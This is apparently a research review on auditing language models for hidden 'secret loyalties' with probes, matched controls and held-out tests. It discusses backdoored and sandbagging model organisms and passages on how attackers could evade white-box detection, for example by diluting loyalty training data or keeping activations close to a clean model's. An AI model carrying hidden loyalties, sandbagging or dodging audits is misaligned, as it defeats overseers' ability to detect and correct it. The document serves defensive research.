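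### Liking the principal or acting on its interests

The separation doesn't reveal what the loyal model would do for its principal. To investigate this, 2vane gave the models decisions with two options and fitted the regression

y = α + βm + γc.

Here y measures how strongly the model favours the principal. It is the log-probability of the answer that favours the principal minus the log-probability of the other answer. The variable m is how much the principal has at stake, and c is another feature of the decision, which the regression controls for so that β reflects only the principal's stakes. The constant α measures how much the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes, and β measures how much more it favours the principal as the stakes rise.

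For example, suppose two models must each recommend one of two suppliers, one of which is the principal, and c is zero. The first model has α = 1.5 and β = 0, and the second has α = 0 and β = 0.8. Their chances of recommending the principal are as follows.

| Principal's stake, m | Liking only (α = 1.5, β = 0) | Sensitive to stakes (α = 0, β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 69% |
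| 3 | 82% | 92% |

The first model's bias would show up in trivial choices. The second model would seem fair in those and help the principal most when the stakes were highest, which makes it more dangerous and harder to catch with low-stakes tests.

In both model families, 2vane found that the loyal models favoured one company more than their controls did, but that this preference did not depend on the stakes. Whether this counts as a secret loyalty depends on the definition. A steady bias towards one company can certainly advance its interests, which is enough to meet Kwon and colleagues' definition. It falls short of the flexible pursuit of the principal's interests that Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

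The finding may also reflect this model's training more than loyalties in general. Training on about 120 changed answers can teach a model to choose a name without teaching it to weigh how much the choice benefits the party named. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may also be bad at weighing stakes of any kind. An auditor could check this by varying the stakes for other parties. If the model ignored those too, a β near zero would be little evidence about its loyalty.

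The regression uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, which are outputs rather than activations. The probe detected a difference between two models, and a behavioural test was used to interpret the difference. An auditor who already suspected a particular principal could run the regression without a probe if they had access to the answer probabilities. If they could see only the text of the answers, they could estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times.

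### Did the probe beat black-box audits?

The *LoyalLens* project page claims that white-box detection works where black-box audits fail. 2vane compares the AUROC of 1.00 with the zero detections that Lamerton and Roger reported at levels 1 to 3. 2vane says this comparison keeps the target fixed and changes only the auditor's access, but the two studies differed in several other ways.

| | Lamerton and Roger's static audits | 2vane's probe |
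|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Encourages extreme action that favours a politician | Favours a fictional principal in decisions |
| Training data | About 60,000 conversations for the main models | Same data as the control except for about 120 answer tokens |
| What the auditor had | One model, with the principal unknown at levels 1 to 3 | A loyal model and a matched control, with labels saying which was which |
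| What counted as success | Getting the model to admit the loyalty or show the loyal behaviour | Ranking the loyal model's activations above the control's |

The models came from the same Qwen2.5-1.5B family, but they had different loyalties, installed in different ways. 2vane acknowledges that the metrics differ and that the project's comparison table is not a leaderboard. The same caution should apply to the main claim, because the 0% detection rate and the AUROC of 1.00 measure performance on different tasks. The probe's task was easier because its training labels already identified the loyal model, whereas an auditor at level 1 did not know that secret loyalties were possible.

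A black-box auditor might also have done far better with a matched control. With both models' token probabilities, an auditor could tell Lamerton and Roger's models from the originals using a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, so separating two models on dormant inputs doesn't always require activations. The regression detected 2vane's loyalty from the models' answers, so a black-box auditor who tested decisions instead of asking for confessions might have found it too.

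A fair comparison would test both methods on the same loyal models with the same controls, and would require both to identify the principal. *LoyalLens* shows that a loyalty can leave a difference in activations even on prompts unrelated to it, but many other kinds of training can do the same.

### Traces of harmless training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Of the others, some gave bad advice, some hid a word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

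The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens, they computed

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

in the middle layer and averaged it over the texts. They then translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. The cat-loving model, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

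An AI agent given these clues and five queries to the models worked out the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent given 50 queries but no clues did so for 39%.

These results make a perfect AUROC on dormant inputs much less surprising. If training on cake recipes shifts a model's activations on random web pages, a probe could distinguish that model from the original even if neither had a hidden loyalty. Telling the two apart on unrelated text doesn't show that the trained model's outputs or actions advance anyone's interests.

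Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by favouring that subject in every context. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected, but made two of the three better at predicting unrelated text.

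Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even when it made up only one part in eleven of the data. When it made up half, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5 for identifying the training, though some models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

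Many model organisms may therefore be easier to interpret than a model with a real hidden loyalty. An attacker who hides loyalty examples in a large and varied dataset might leave a much fainter trace. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models, in which ordinary chats made up at least 87.5% of the data, would be a good test of this. A probe trained on labelled activations might still separate the models when the trace is fainter, but the auditor would find it harder to work out what the difference was about.

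One of the study's results is encouraging for an auditor without a matched control. For five false facts and two model families, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw language model underlying it, even though this comparison also included all the changes from chat training.

### Making a substitute for the control

An auditor with no clean version of the suspect can try to make a stand-in. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The stand-in learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but if none of those prompts triggers the hidden behaviour, it has no chance to learn that part. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and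 score each prompt x by

score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(stand-in), h(suspect))],

where the sum runs over the layers and cos is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. A high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in a way the stand-in didn't learn.

This method uses two models to find unusual moments in one of them, without labelled examples or knowledge of the trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group even though they lacked the obsessive tone, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor could have guessed the trigger by reading these related prompts, which were among the highest-scoring.

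The method might suit secret loyalties, because an auditor can write prompts about each candidate principal. If prompts about one politician scored far higher than similar prompts about others, that politician would deserve closer investigation. But the method depends on the loyalty staying inactive on ordinary text. If a broad loyalty affected how the model processed many everyday prompts, the stand-in would learn to imitate it and the difference would disappear.

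An attacker can also train the suspect model to stay close to the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues found that the Harry Potter backdoor then worked between 13% and 48% of the time, instead of always. They take this as evidence that hiding a backdoor from the method makes it less reliable. But in the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 31st of the 518 groups. An attacker might accept the lower reliability, since a loyalty that works half the time can still do a lot of harm.

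The stand-in also does not show why a difference exists. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B for political censorship, prompts on topics sensitive in China scored about 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A similar comparison of two versions of Llama 2, an American model, showed no such spike. The Qwen result therefore seems to reflect something about that model's training, but they do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. A charge of secret loyalty implies that someone did, so it needs evidence about who trained the model and what they meant it to do.

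## Checking the probe on loyalties it was not trained on

A negative probe result is reassuring only if the probe would probably have flagged a loyal model. Suppose a probe has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it clears 99% of clean models. If its sensitivity is 95%, it clears only 5% of loyal models, and a negative result is strong evidence that a model is clean. If its sensitivity is 10%, it clears 90% of loyal models, and a negative result is very weak evidence.

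Sensitivity also varies with the kind of loyalty. Suppose a probe flags nine of ten models loyal to a state but only two of ten loyal to an ideology. Its overall sensitivity is 55%, but an auditor who suspects loyalty to an ideology should use the 20% figure. If nobody has tested the probe on the kind of loyalty the auditor suspects, the best available guide is how well it did on other kinds that its builders kept out of the training data.

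### What to hold out

Testing a probe on prompts kept out of its training data shows whether it works on new prompts for the same loyal model. To find out whether it works on new loyalties, a tester has to choose a feature of the examples, remove every example with one value of that feature from the training data, train the probe on the rest, and test it on the removed examples. The tester then repeats this for each of the feature's other values.

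| What the tester holds out | What a fall in sensitivity would suggest |
|---|---|
| A principal, or a whole category of principals | The probe relies on who the principal is |
| A scenario, such as all prompts about government contracts | The probe relies on the subject or wording of its training prompts |
| A training method | The probe relies on a side effect of how the loyalty got into the model |
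| A model family | The method relies on something peculiar to the models it was developed on |

A tester can't apply a probe directly to a new model family. An activation has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5B Qwen-2.5 model but 8,192 in a 70B Llama model, so w·h is undefined if w comes from one and h from the other. The tester has to build loyal models in the new family and train a new probe on them. This tests the procedure for making probes, which an auditor would also have to follow for an unfamiliar kind of model.

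As in the null tests, the test set also needs clean models fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. The most useful ones resemble loyal models, such as a customer service model that openly recommends its owner's products, or a news summariser trained mostly on one country's politics. The tester sets the threshold using some of these models, estimates the false-positive rate on others, and reports the sensitivity at that threshold.

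Each model counts once in these estimates, however many prompts it answers. If a probe flags eight of ten held-out loyal models, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. Even if it flags all ten, the interval starts at 72%. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate precisely. If the probe flags none of ten clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. A tester with 20 or 30 clean models should report sensitivity at a false-positive rate of about 10%, because the data can't support a stricter threshold.

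### New principals

2vane's probe direction failed to transfer from one principal to another, but one failure doesn't show whether the problem is general. The ten loyal models that xero91 built at the same hackathon allow a better test. All ten are versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each has a matched control made by the same recipe. When its activation condition is met, each loyal model frames a narrow topic in its principal's favour without disclosing the loyalty. The principals are real but anonymous, and fall into five categories.

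| Category of principal | Loyal models | Activation rate | Best black-box detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 4 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Corporation | 2 | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| AI company executive | 1 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Political leader | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Ideology or movement | 2 | 0.50 to 0.92 | 0.4 |

Black-box audits did much better here than in Lamerton and Roger's study, where the static techniques averaged about 10% even when the auditor knew everything. However, xero91 reports the maximum for each model, which will usually be well above the average, and the two projects may not have counted detections in the same way. The samples also seem tiny, since every detection rate is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit five attempts per model. If so, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 62% for a rate of 0.2 and from 38% to 96% for a rate of 0.8. The table therefore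 can't show that loyalty to a corporation is easier to expose than loyalty to a state.

Two of the models, one loyal to an AI executive and one to an ideology, scored only about 0.5 for "activation selectivity". This suggests they often favoured the principal when the activation condition was absent. A tester using these two models might think a probe had found a dormant loyalty when the loyalty was active.

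xero91's model card mentions at least 28 pairwise tests of transfer between principals. The card doesn't give their results, and a search in October 2026 did not find the companion report that is supposed to contain them. It therefore remains unclear whether 2vane's failure was typical.

Even if 28 results were available, they would be weaker evidence than 28 independent experiments. Eight models form 28 pairs, and each model appears in seven of them, so one unusual model could distort a quarter of the results. Pairwise tests can also miss a general sign of loyalty, because a probe trained on one principal can rely on anything that distinguishes that loyal model from its control, including facts about the principal. Training a single probe on the loyalties from four categories favours whatever those loyalties have in common, so that probe might transfer to the fifth category even if all the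 pairwise probes failed.

Success would still only show that the probe works for new principals, because the ten loyalties share a base model, a training method and a type of action. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. All ten loyalties could share a side effect of this training that a real loyalty would lack. Forethought's research agenda calls for shared model organisms, as well as evaluation suites for specific principals. These would let testers vary more than the principal.

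### New scenarios

In 2026, researchers tested probes meant to detect collusion between AI agents on scenarios that were not in the probes' training data. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts about group decisions, half with an instruction to act honestly and half with an instruction to collude. They then trained a separate probe on the last-token activations at each of nine layers.

The researchers first split the prompts in the usual way, so that prompts from the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data. The AUROC was between about 0.60 and 0.66. When they then held out one whole scenario at a time, the AUROC fell to roughly 0.55 to 0.60, though it stayed slightly above 0.60 at two layers.

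The fall in AUROC is weak evidence that the probe relied on the details of particular scenarios. It was at most 0.06 at any layer, and the standard error of the average was about 0.05, because the AUROC varied a lot between the roughly 50 scenarios, which had only four prompts each. The two tests also measure slightly different things, because the first compares prompts from all scenarios with each other, while the second compares only prompts within a scenario. The clearest result is that the probe performed poorly in both tests.

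A baseline classifier that only counted words in the instructions could clearly tell the two kinds of prompt apart, partly because the collusion instructions named the option that the agents were meant to push. The probes at the last token mostly failed to detect this difference. A probe can therefore miss a difference that is plain in the text, so a low score doesn't show that the model's activations carry no sign of a loyalty.

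The labels also recorded what the prompt told the model to do, not whether the model did it. Some agents may have ignored the instruction to collude, leaving no collusion for the probe to detect. Loyalty tests have the same problem when a model organism acts on its loyalty only half the time. The tester should check what the model did in each conversation and report separate results for those in which the loyalty affected the answer.

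### New kinds of deception and new models

Researchers have done far more held-out testing on probes for lies and deception than on probes for hidden loyalties. The results matter here because both kinds of probe work in the same way.

The best-known positive result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on artificial examples and tested it on more realistic ones. In each training example, a user tells Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and a true statement follows either way. The test scenarios included an AI trader that hid its insider trading from its manager, and a model that followed instructions to answer dangerous science questions wrongly. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on all four test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary chat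 prompts, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

But the probe also flagged many honest replies in the test scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it was partly detecting that the situation was related to deception. The 1% false-positive rate therefore applied to ordinary chat, not to honest replies in situations where a lie would have been useful. Loyalty audits could easily have the same problem. If an auditor sets the threshold on everyday questions and then asks about a controversial politician, a clean model's score might exceed it simply because the subject is controversial.

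The results were also sensitive to the choice of layer. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive replies in the two insider-trading test sets at the same false-positive rate. It still separated honest from deceptive replies reasonably well overall, so the failure was hard to see from the AUROC. An auditor with no examples of the active loyalty could not tell that the probe was at the wrong layer.

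*Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* reports an attempt to repeat the work on Qwen 3.5-4B. The AUROC was 0.976 for separating deceptive role-play from honest role-play, but only 0.642 for separating it from ordinary chat. Probes trained on one kind of deception did worse than chance on another. The new model was from a different family and much smaller, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

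Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection competition that Team JSR entered, provided a larger comparison in July 2026. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, using two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table shows the AUROC of two of the organisers' baselines, as reported by EleutherAI, a research group that led the competition for most of the month.

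| Baseline | Dataset | Nemotron | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Iris | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | Notus | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Another model that reads the transcript | Iris | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Another model that reads the transcript | Notus | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Testing this probe only on Qwen with the Iris dataset would have made it look excellent, but its results were close to chance on Nemotron with the same dataset and on Gemma with the other. The black-box baseline still worked well when the model changed but not when the dataset changed, so probes are not the only method that can transfer poorly.

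EleutherAI had similar results with more than ten of its own probes, which often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on held-out data. After the competition, its researchers tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, where honest replies tended to get higher deception scores than deceptive ones. An auditor could correct this by reversing the sign of the score, but would need labelled examples to know that it needs reversing.

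EleutherAI's best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.945 with access to the models' internals and 0.926 without. Even the detector with access used a probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims that another model could check.

These figures may overstate how well all the detectors work, because many of the lies were easy to spot. One model, for example, claimed that Fiji was a brand of bottled water. EleutherAI suspects that the model organisms were too transparent. The competition also used the definition of lying from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. Liars' Bench asks a model the same question repeatedly without any pressure to lie, treats a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counts a later statement that contradicts this belief as a lie. A loyal model could avoid lying by mentioning only the facts that help its principal, so even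 a perfect score on Liars' Bench would be weak evidence that a detector is sensitive to loyalties.

Another experiment by EleutherAI shows how a detector can do well without finding any trace of a lie in the reply. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model claims not to know the answer. Three other models judged which of these claims were lies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have worked out which questions were easy enough for Gemma to answer. This is another reason to give loyal and clean models the same prompts.

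### Clean models that look suspicious

Most of these tests used clean examples that nobody had designed to fool a detector. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include such examples. In this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their true abilities in tests. There were two sandbaggers:

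- Cedar imitated a weaker model on a broad range of tasks unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only if the description of its tools used the standard formatting.

The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of a weak model with extra layers that did nothing.

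Before it was allowed to train the models, the blue team judged only one of the five correctly. It wrongly put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, even though Yew copied the weak model that the team used as its trusted reference. The team had expected Yew to be more capable than the reference model, so it interpreted Yew's failures as deliberate. The game's scoring rules also encouraged extreme probabilities, but the mistake was still striking.

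The blue team's probes would have done somewhat better than its final verdicts. The probes were trained on nearly the same examples as those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and they gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on these scores, and declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when it had the password.

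The team had some reason to be wary. Double negatives and repeated options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and nobody found a clean way to correct for this. Maple also looked suspicious at first, because the blue team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. The probes also missed Oak altogether, since its scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't.

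Oak also had Baobab's odd habits and Cedar didn't, and the red team trained the two models differently, so their results don't establish that probes catch broad sandbagging and miss narrow sandbagging, or that the same would hold for broad and narrow loyalties. Taylor and colleagues point out that the ten models they studied, five of them in an earlier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

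The blue team did have a useful check, which was to tell each model to underperform and see whether the deception score rose as performance fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team discarded that probe instead of treating Oak's scores as a sign of innocence. An auditor could similarly tell a suspect model to favour a named company covertly, then see whether the loyalty score rises. If it doesn't, a low score in the real audit is no evidence that the model lacks a hidden loyalty. If it does, the auditor knows only that the probe responds when the model follows an instruction to be loyal, and a loyalty that came from training might produce different internal states.

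Taylor and colleagues also describe a problem with comparing a model's scores to its own baseline. A broad loyalty could produce suspicious activations even in the ordinary conversations that supply the baseline, so the model's scores elsewhere would look normal and the loyalty could escape detection. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking the baseline from a matched control, if there is one.

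### Do model organisms resemble real loyalties?

Held-out tests can only use loyalties that somebody has built, so even thorough tests would overstate a probe's sensitivity if real loyalties are harder to find. The sandbagging exercise shows how much the builder's effort matters. In the trial game, the red team barely tried to win, and the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. In the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model and gave harmless models odd habits, and the blue team failed badly.

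Even in the final game, the rules forbade the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a real attacker could do. The card for xero91's ten loyalties doesn't mention any attempt to hide them from probes either. A probe's results on models like these are best read as an estimate of its sensitivity against an attacker who does not expect an audit of the model's internals.

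Lamerton and Roger say they tried to build a loyalty closer to a real future one than earlier work had, by poisoning the data used in the later stages of training. Such realism can greatly affect whether a probe works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that simple probes that had worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents did not work on a more realistic model organism, which Wen and colleagues made by training a model with an imperfect reward signal.

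Real loyalties could also be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers may have learned a reflex, without representing themselves as deliberately underperforming. They suspect that probes would do better on a model with a clearer representation of what it was doing. A broad loyalty requires a model to work out what would help its principal, which might give a probe more to detect than a narrow habit of praising one company would. A probe's measured sensitivity could therefore be too high or too low, so an auditor can't correct for the error by lowering every probe's figure by a fixed amount.

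Model organisms can also be unrealistically brittle. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt and to deny having done so. It obeyed 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. They then trained it to admit its factual mistakes, a form of honesty training that other researchers had proposed as an auditing tool. Afterwards, it confessed 59% of the time but obeyed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

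Training on just 500 examples of ordinary question answering also reduced obedience to about 8%, so the drop was not specific to the honesty training. A simpler model, trained never to say the word "smile", said it in 175 of 200 test conversations after training on 4,000 ordinary examples. A model trained to treat a false claim about a celebrity as true kept more of its trained behaviour, though the share of answers that reflected the claim still fell from 77% to 29%. Some of this loss may be because the ordinary examples were written in a different style from the models' own answers, which would force larger changes to the weights.

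An auditor who fine-tunes a suspect model should therefore keep an untouched copy and run the probe on that. If the fine-tuning has removed the loyalty, a negative result on the altered model is no evidence about the original. Removing a behaviour can also help an auditor find it. In the sandbagging game, training Cedar on one correct answer to a task restored its full performance, and this jump finally exposed it. A jump in test scores is easy to see, but an auditor who doesn't know what a loyalty does is unlikely to notice when it stops.

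Brittleness also limits which attacks a model organism can represent. A loyalty planted early in a model's development must survive all later training to be present in the finished model. A loyalty that disappears after 500 ordinary examples would not survive, and a probe that detects it may not detect a more durable one. Testers could make their model organisms more realistic by training each one further on ordinary data, checking that it still favours its principal when the activation condition is met, and measuring the probe's sensitivity only on the models that do.

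## What a negative probe result leaves open

Held-out tests cover only loyalties that somebody has already built. A negative result would be much stronger evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty if every loyal model had to contain something a probe could find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on what backdoor research can offer against secret loyalties, argues that something close to this is true.

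### Does a loyal model have to represent its principal?

According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a loyal model, unlike a standard backdoor, must represent whom it serves, because it has to decide when helping this principal is worth the risk of detection. It must therefore distinguish the principal from other actors and give the principal's interests a special status, which gives a probe a definite target.

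According to the essay, the model may go through this process on every input, even when it ends up doing nothing. Deciding not to act still involves considering the principal and the risks, which could leave traces in the model's activations even though its answer is ordinary.

The argument is strongest for broad loyalties. According to the essay, if a password activates the loyalty, the traces may appear only when the password is present. A narrow loyalty may not involve anyone's interests. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty by its effect on output probabilities, and a model can meet that definition without representing what the principal wants.

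Kwon and colleagues agree in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that the target is well defined: whether one entity guides the model's actions in a way that comparable entities do not. But they point out that loyalty to an entity may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge of it. A model with no hidden loyalty has still been trained on far more text about a US president than about the mayor of a small town, so its activations will differ between the two, and a probe may wrongly classify that difference as loyalty.

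One way to separate them is to compare how the model processes actions that would benefit a candidate principal and actions that would harm the same candidate. For a candidate X, let

g(X) = (average score when an action benefits X) − (average score when it harms X),

with prompts that are otherwise the same. Fame should raise both averages about equally, so it mostly cancels out. But clean models also have preferences. Most would treat harm to the Red Cross differently from harm to a drug cartel. The auditor should therefore compare g(X) with the values for many similar entities, such as other heads of government. A value far outside their range would justify a closer look, although favourable news coverage in the training data could also produce one. A value inside the range would not rule out a mild loyalty.

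Kwon and colleagues also say that a narrow loyalty may work through a direct association between a trigger and a response, which could leave less trace in the model's internal states. A model that recommends one company whenever a user asks about cloud storage may have learned only to associate the topic with the name. Lamerton and Roger's models fall somewhere in between. They usually behaved normally when the conversation concerned the wrong politician, so their activations must distinguish the right politician from others when a user expresses extreme views. But those activations need not contain anything about the politician's interests, and the difference need not appear in conversations about other subjects.

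If a model helps the principal but refuses to help somebody else in the same situation, its internal states must differ between the two cases. The model computes its next-token probabilities from its final activations, so two prompts that lead to different probabilities must have different final activations. This holds for every loyalty, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is, what form it takes, or whether it appears on the prompts an auditor uses.

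### Looking for the wrong principal or in the wrong place

Suppose that loyalty to a principal shifts a model's activations by a vector Δ. The probe's score then changes by

w·Δ = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. If the probe learned w from loyalty to one politician, and loyalty to another shifts the activations in an unrelated direction, the angle will be close to 90 degrees and the score will hardly move. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√1536, or 0.026. A shift that would raise a well-aimed probe's score by 4 standard deviations would raise this one's by about 0.1. Unrelated directions would explain why 2vane's probe did not transfer between principals.

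The auditor could train a separate probe for each candidate, but the false alarms would add up. If each probe has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, 25 probes will produce at least one false alarm on 22% of clean models, and 500 probes on more than 99%. To keep the overall rate at 1% with 500 candidates, each probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. Confirming that rate would take roughly 150,000 clean models, and with stricter thresholds the probes would miss more models that have hidden loyalties.

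Even if the probe tests for the right principal, it may read the wrong layer or token. A model may compute who would benefit from an answer only after the layer the probe reads, and later layers can partly cancel what earlier ones added. As with KL divergence, averaging over tokens can hide a brief signal. Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1, and a loyalty raises the score of one token in a 500-token reply by 5. The reply's average rises by only 0.01, while the averages of ordinary replies have a standard deviation of about 0.045 even if their tokens vary independently. The highest of 500 ordinary scores is usually around 3, so a probe that reports the highest score would probably detect the loyalty, but it would also be more sensitive than an average to a single unusual token unrelated to any loyalty.

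### Properties that a linear probe can't read

A model's activations can determine a property even if no single direction corresponds to it. Suppose one number, a, is +1 if a decision concerns the principal and −1 if it concerns the principal's rival. Another number, b, is +1 if the outcome is good for that party and −1 if it is bad. The auditor wants to know whether the decision helps the principal.

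| | Good outcome (b = +1) | Bad outcome (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (a = +1) | Helps the principal | Harms the principal |
| Rival (a = −1) | Harms the principal | Helps the principal |

A linear probe computes s = w₁a + w₂b + c. Its scores for the two helpful cases add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two harmful cases. The probe therefore can't score both helpful cases above both harmful ones, whatever its weights. A probe that also uses the product ab separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones perfectly.

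A later layer of the model may compute this product, and a linear probe could then read the answer there. A loyalty that affects the next token must become linearly readable by the final layer. The model rescales its final activation and applies a linear map, so the log-odds between any two tokens are a linear function of the rescaled activation. But the auditor would have to know which tokens to compare, and the loyalty would have to be affecting the next token at the position being probed.

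More flexible probes can find more complicated patterns, but they can also learn irrelevant quirks more easily, and they usually need more labelled examples than an auditor has.

### Signals too weak to stand out

A probe may measure the right property and still miss the loyalty because clean models also differ from one another. Suppose the average scores of clean models follow a bell curve, a loyalty raises a model's average score without changing the spread across models, and the auditor accepts a 1% false-positive rate.

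| Increase caused by the loyalty, in standard deviations of the clean models' averages | Loyal models flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

More prompts help only up to a point. If clean models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model's scores on individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of an average over n prompts is

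√(0.5² + 2²/n).

This is about 0.71 for 16 prompts and 0.51 for 400, and it never falls below 0.5. If a loyalty raises the average by 0.5, the probe will miss about nine loyal models in ten, even with a million prompts. A matched control helps more than extra prompts because it shares most of the suspect model's harmless peculiarities.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a second Chinese model, DeepSeek-7B, for political censorship. The sensitive prompts scored only 0.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 5 in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of DeepSeek's ten highest-scoring prompt groups involved the sensitive topics. This could mean that DeepSeek had little censorship to find, or that the method missed censorship that was there.

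The suspect model may also cause errors, since models can be trained or prompted to mislead white-box audits. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) report that auditors made confident but wrong guesses in tests with two model organisms.

### When the loyalty is dormant

Better probes can help with all of these problems, but no probe can find a loyalty that leaves the activations unchanged on every tested input. The proof is short. Let Q be the loyal model, P a clean one, and h the activations that the probe reads. The probe's score is some function g of those activations. If

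h_Q(x) = h_P(x) for every tested input x,

then g(h_Q(x)) = g(h_P(x)) for every tested input too. The averages, the maximums and every other summary of the scores will also be the same, so the auditor must reach the same verdict on both models. This holds for any function g, linear or not, and for any number of tested inputs.

Models with different weights can have the same activations on some inputs. Similarly, the functions x and x² are equal at 0 and 1, so testing only those values cannot distinguish them, even though they differ at 2. If the activations are close but not identical, a linear probe's scores on the two models can differ by at most the distance between the activations times ‖w‖, the norm of the probe's weight vector. The loyalty then produces one of the weak signals described above.

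2vane could separate a loyal model from its control on dormant inputs, so the two models' activations differed on those inputs. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only when the activations match. Whether they match depends on how much installing the loyalty changed the model's processing of inputs unrelated to it.

Fine-tuning normally causes some spillover, because training adjusts weights that the model uses for many kinds of input and usually rewards correct outputs without penalising changes to the activations that produce them. This fits the results of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where the traces appeared on unrelated text and became fainter when the training data were more varied. A broad loyalty might add to the spillover if the model keeps checking for chances to act on it. An attacker could reduce the spillover by keeping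 the activations close to a clean model's.

A negative result also depends on which inputs were tested. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-7B models with hidden behaviours, using data that included near misses, on which the models were meant to behave normally. They then scored new triggering prompts and new near misses by how much the suspect model's activations differed from those of their stand-in for a clean model.

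| Hidden behaviour | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to overtly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when users reveal emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

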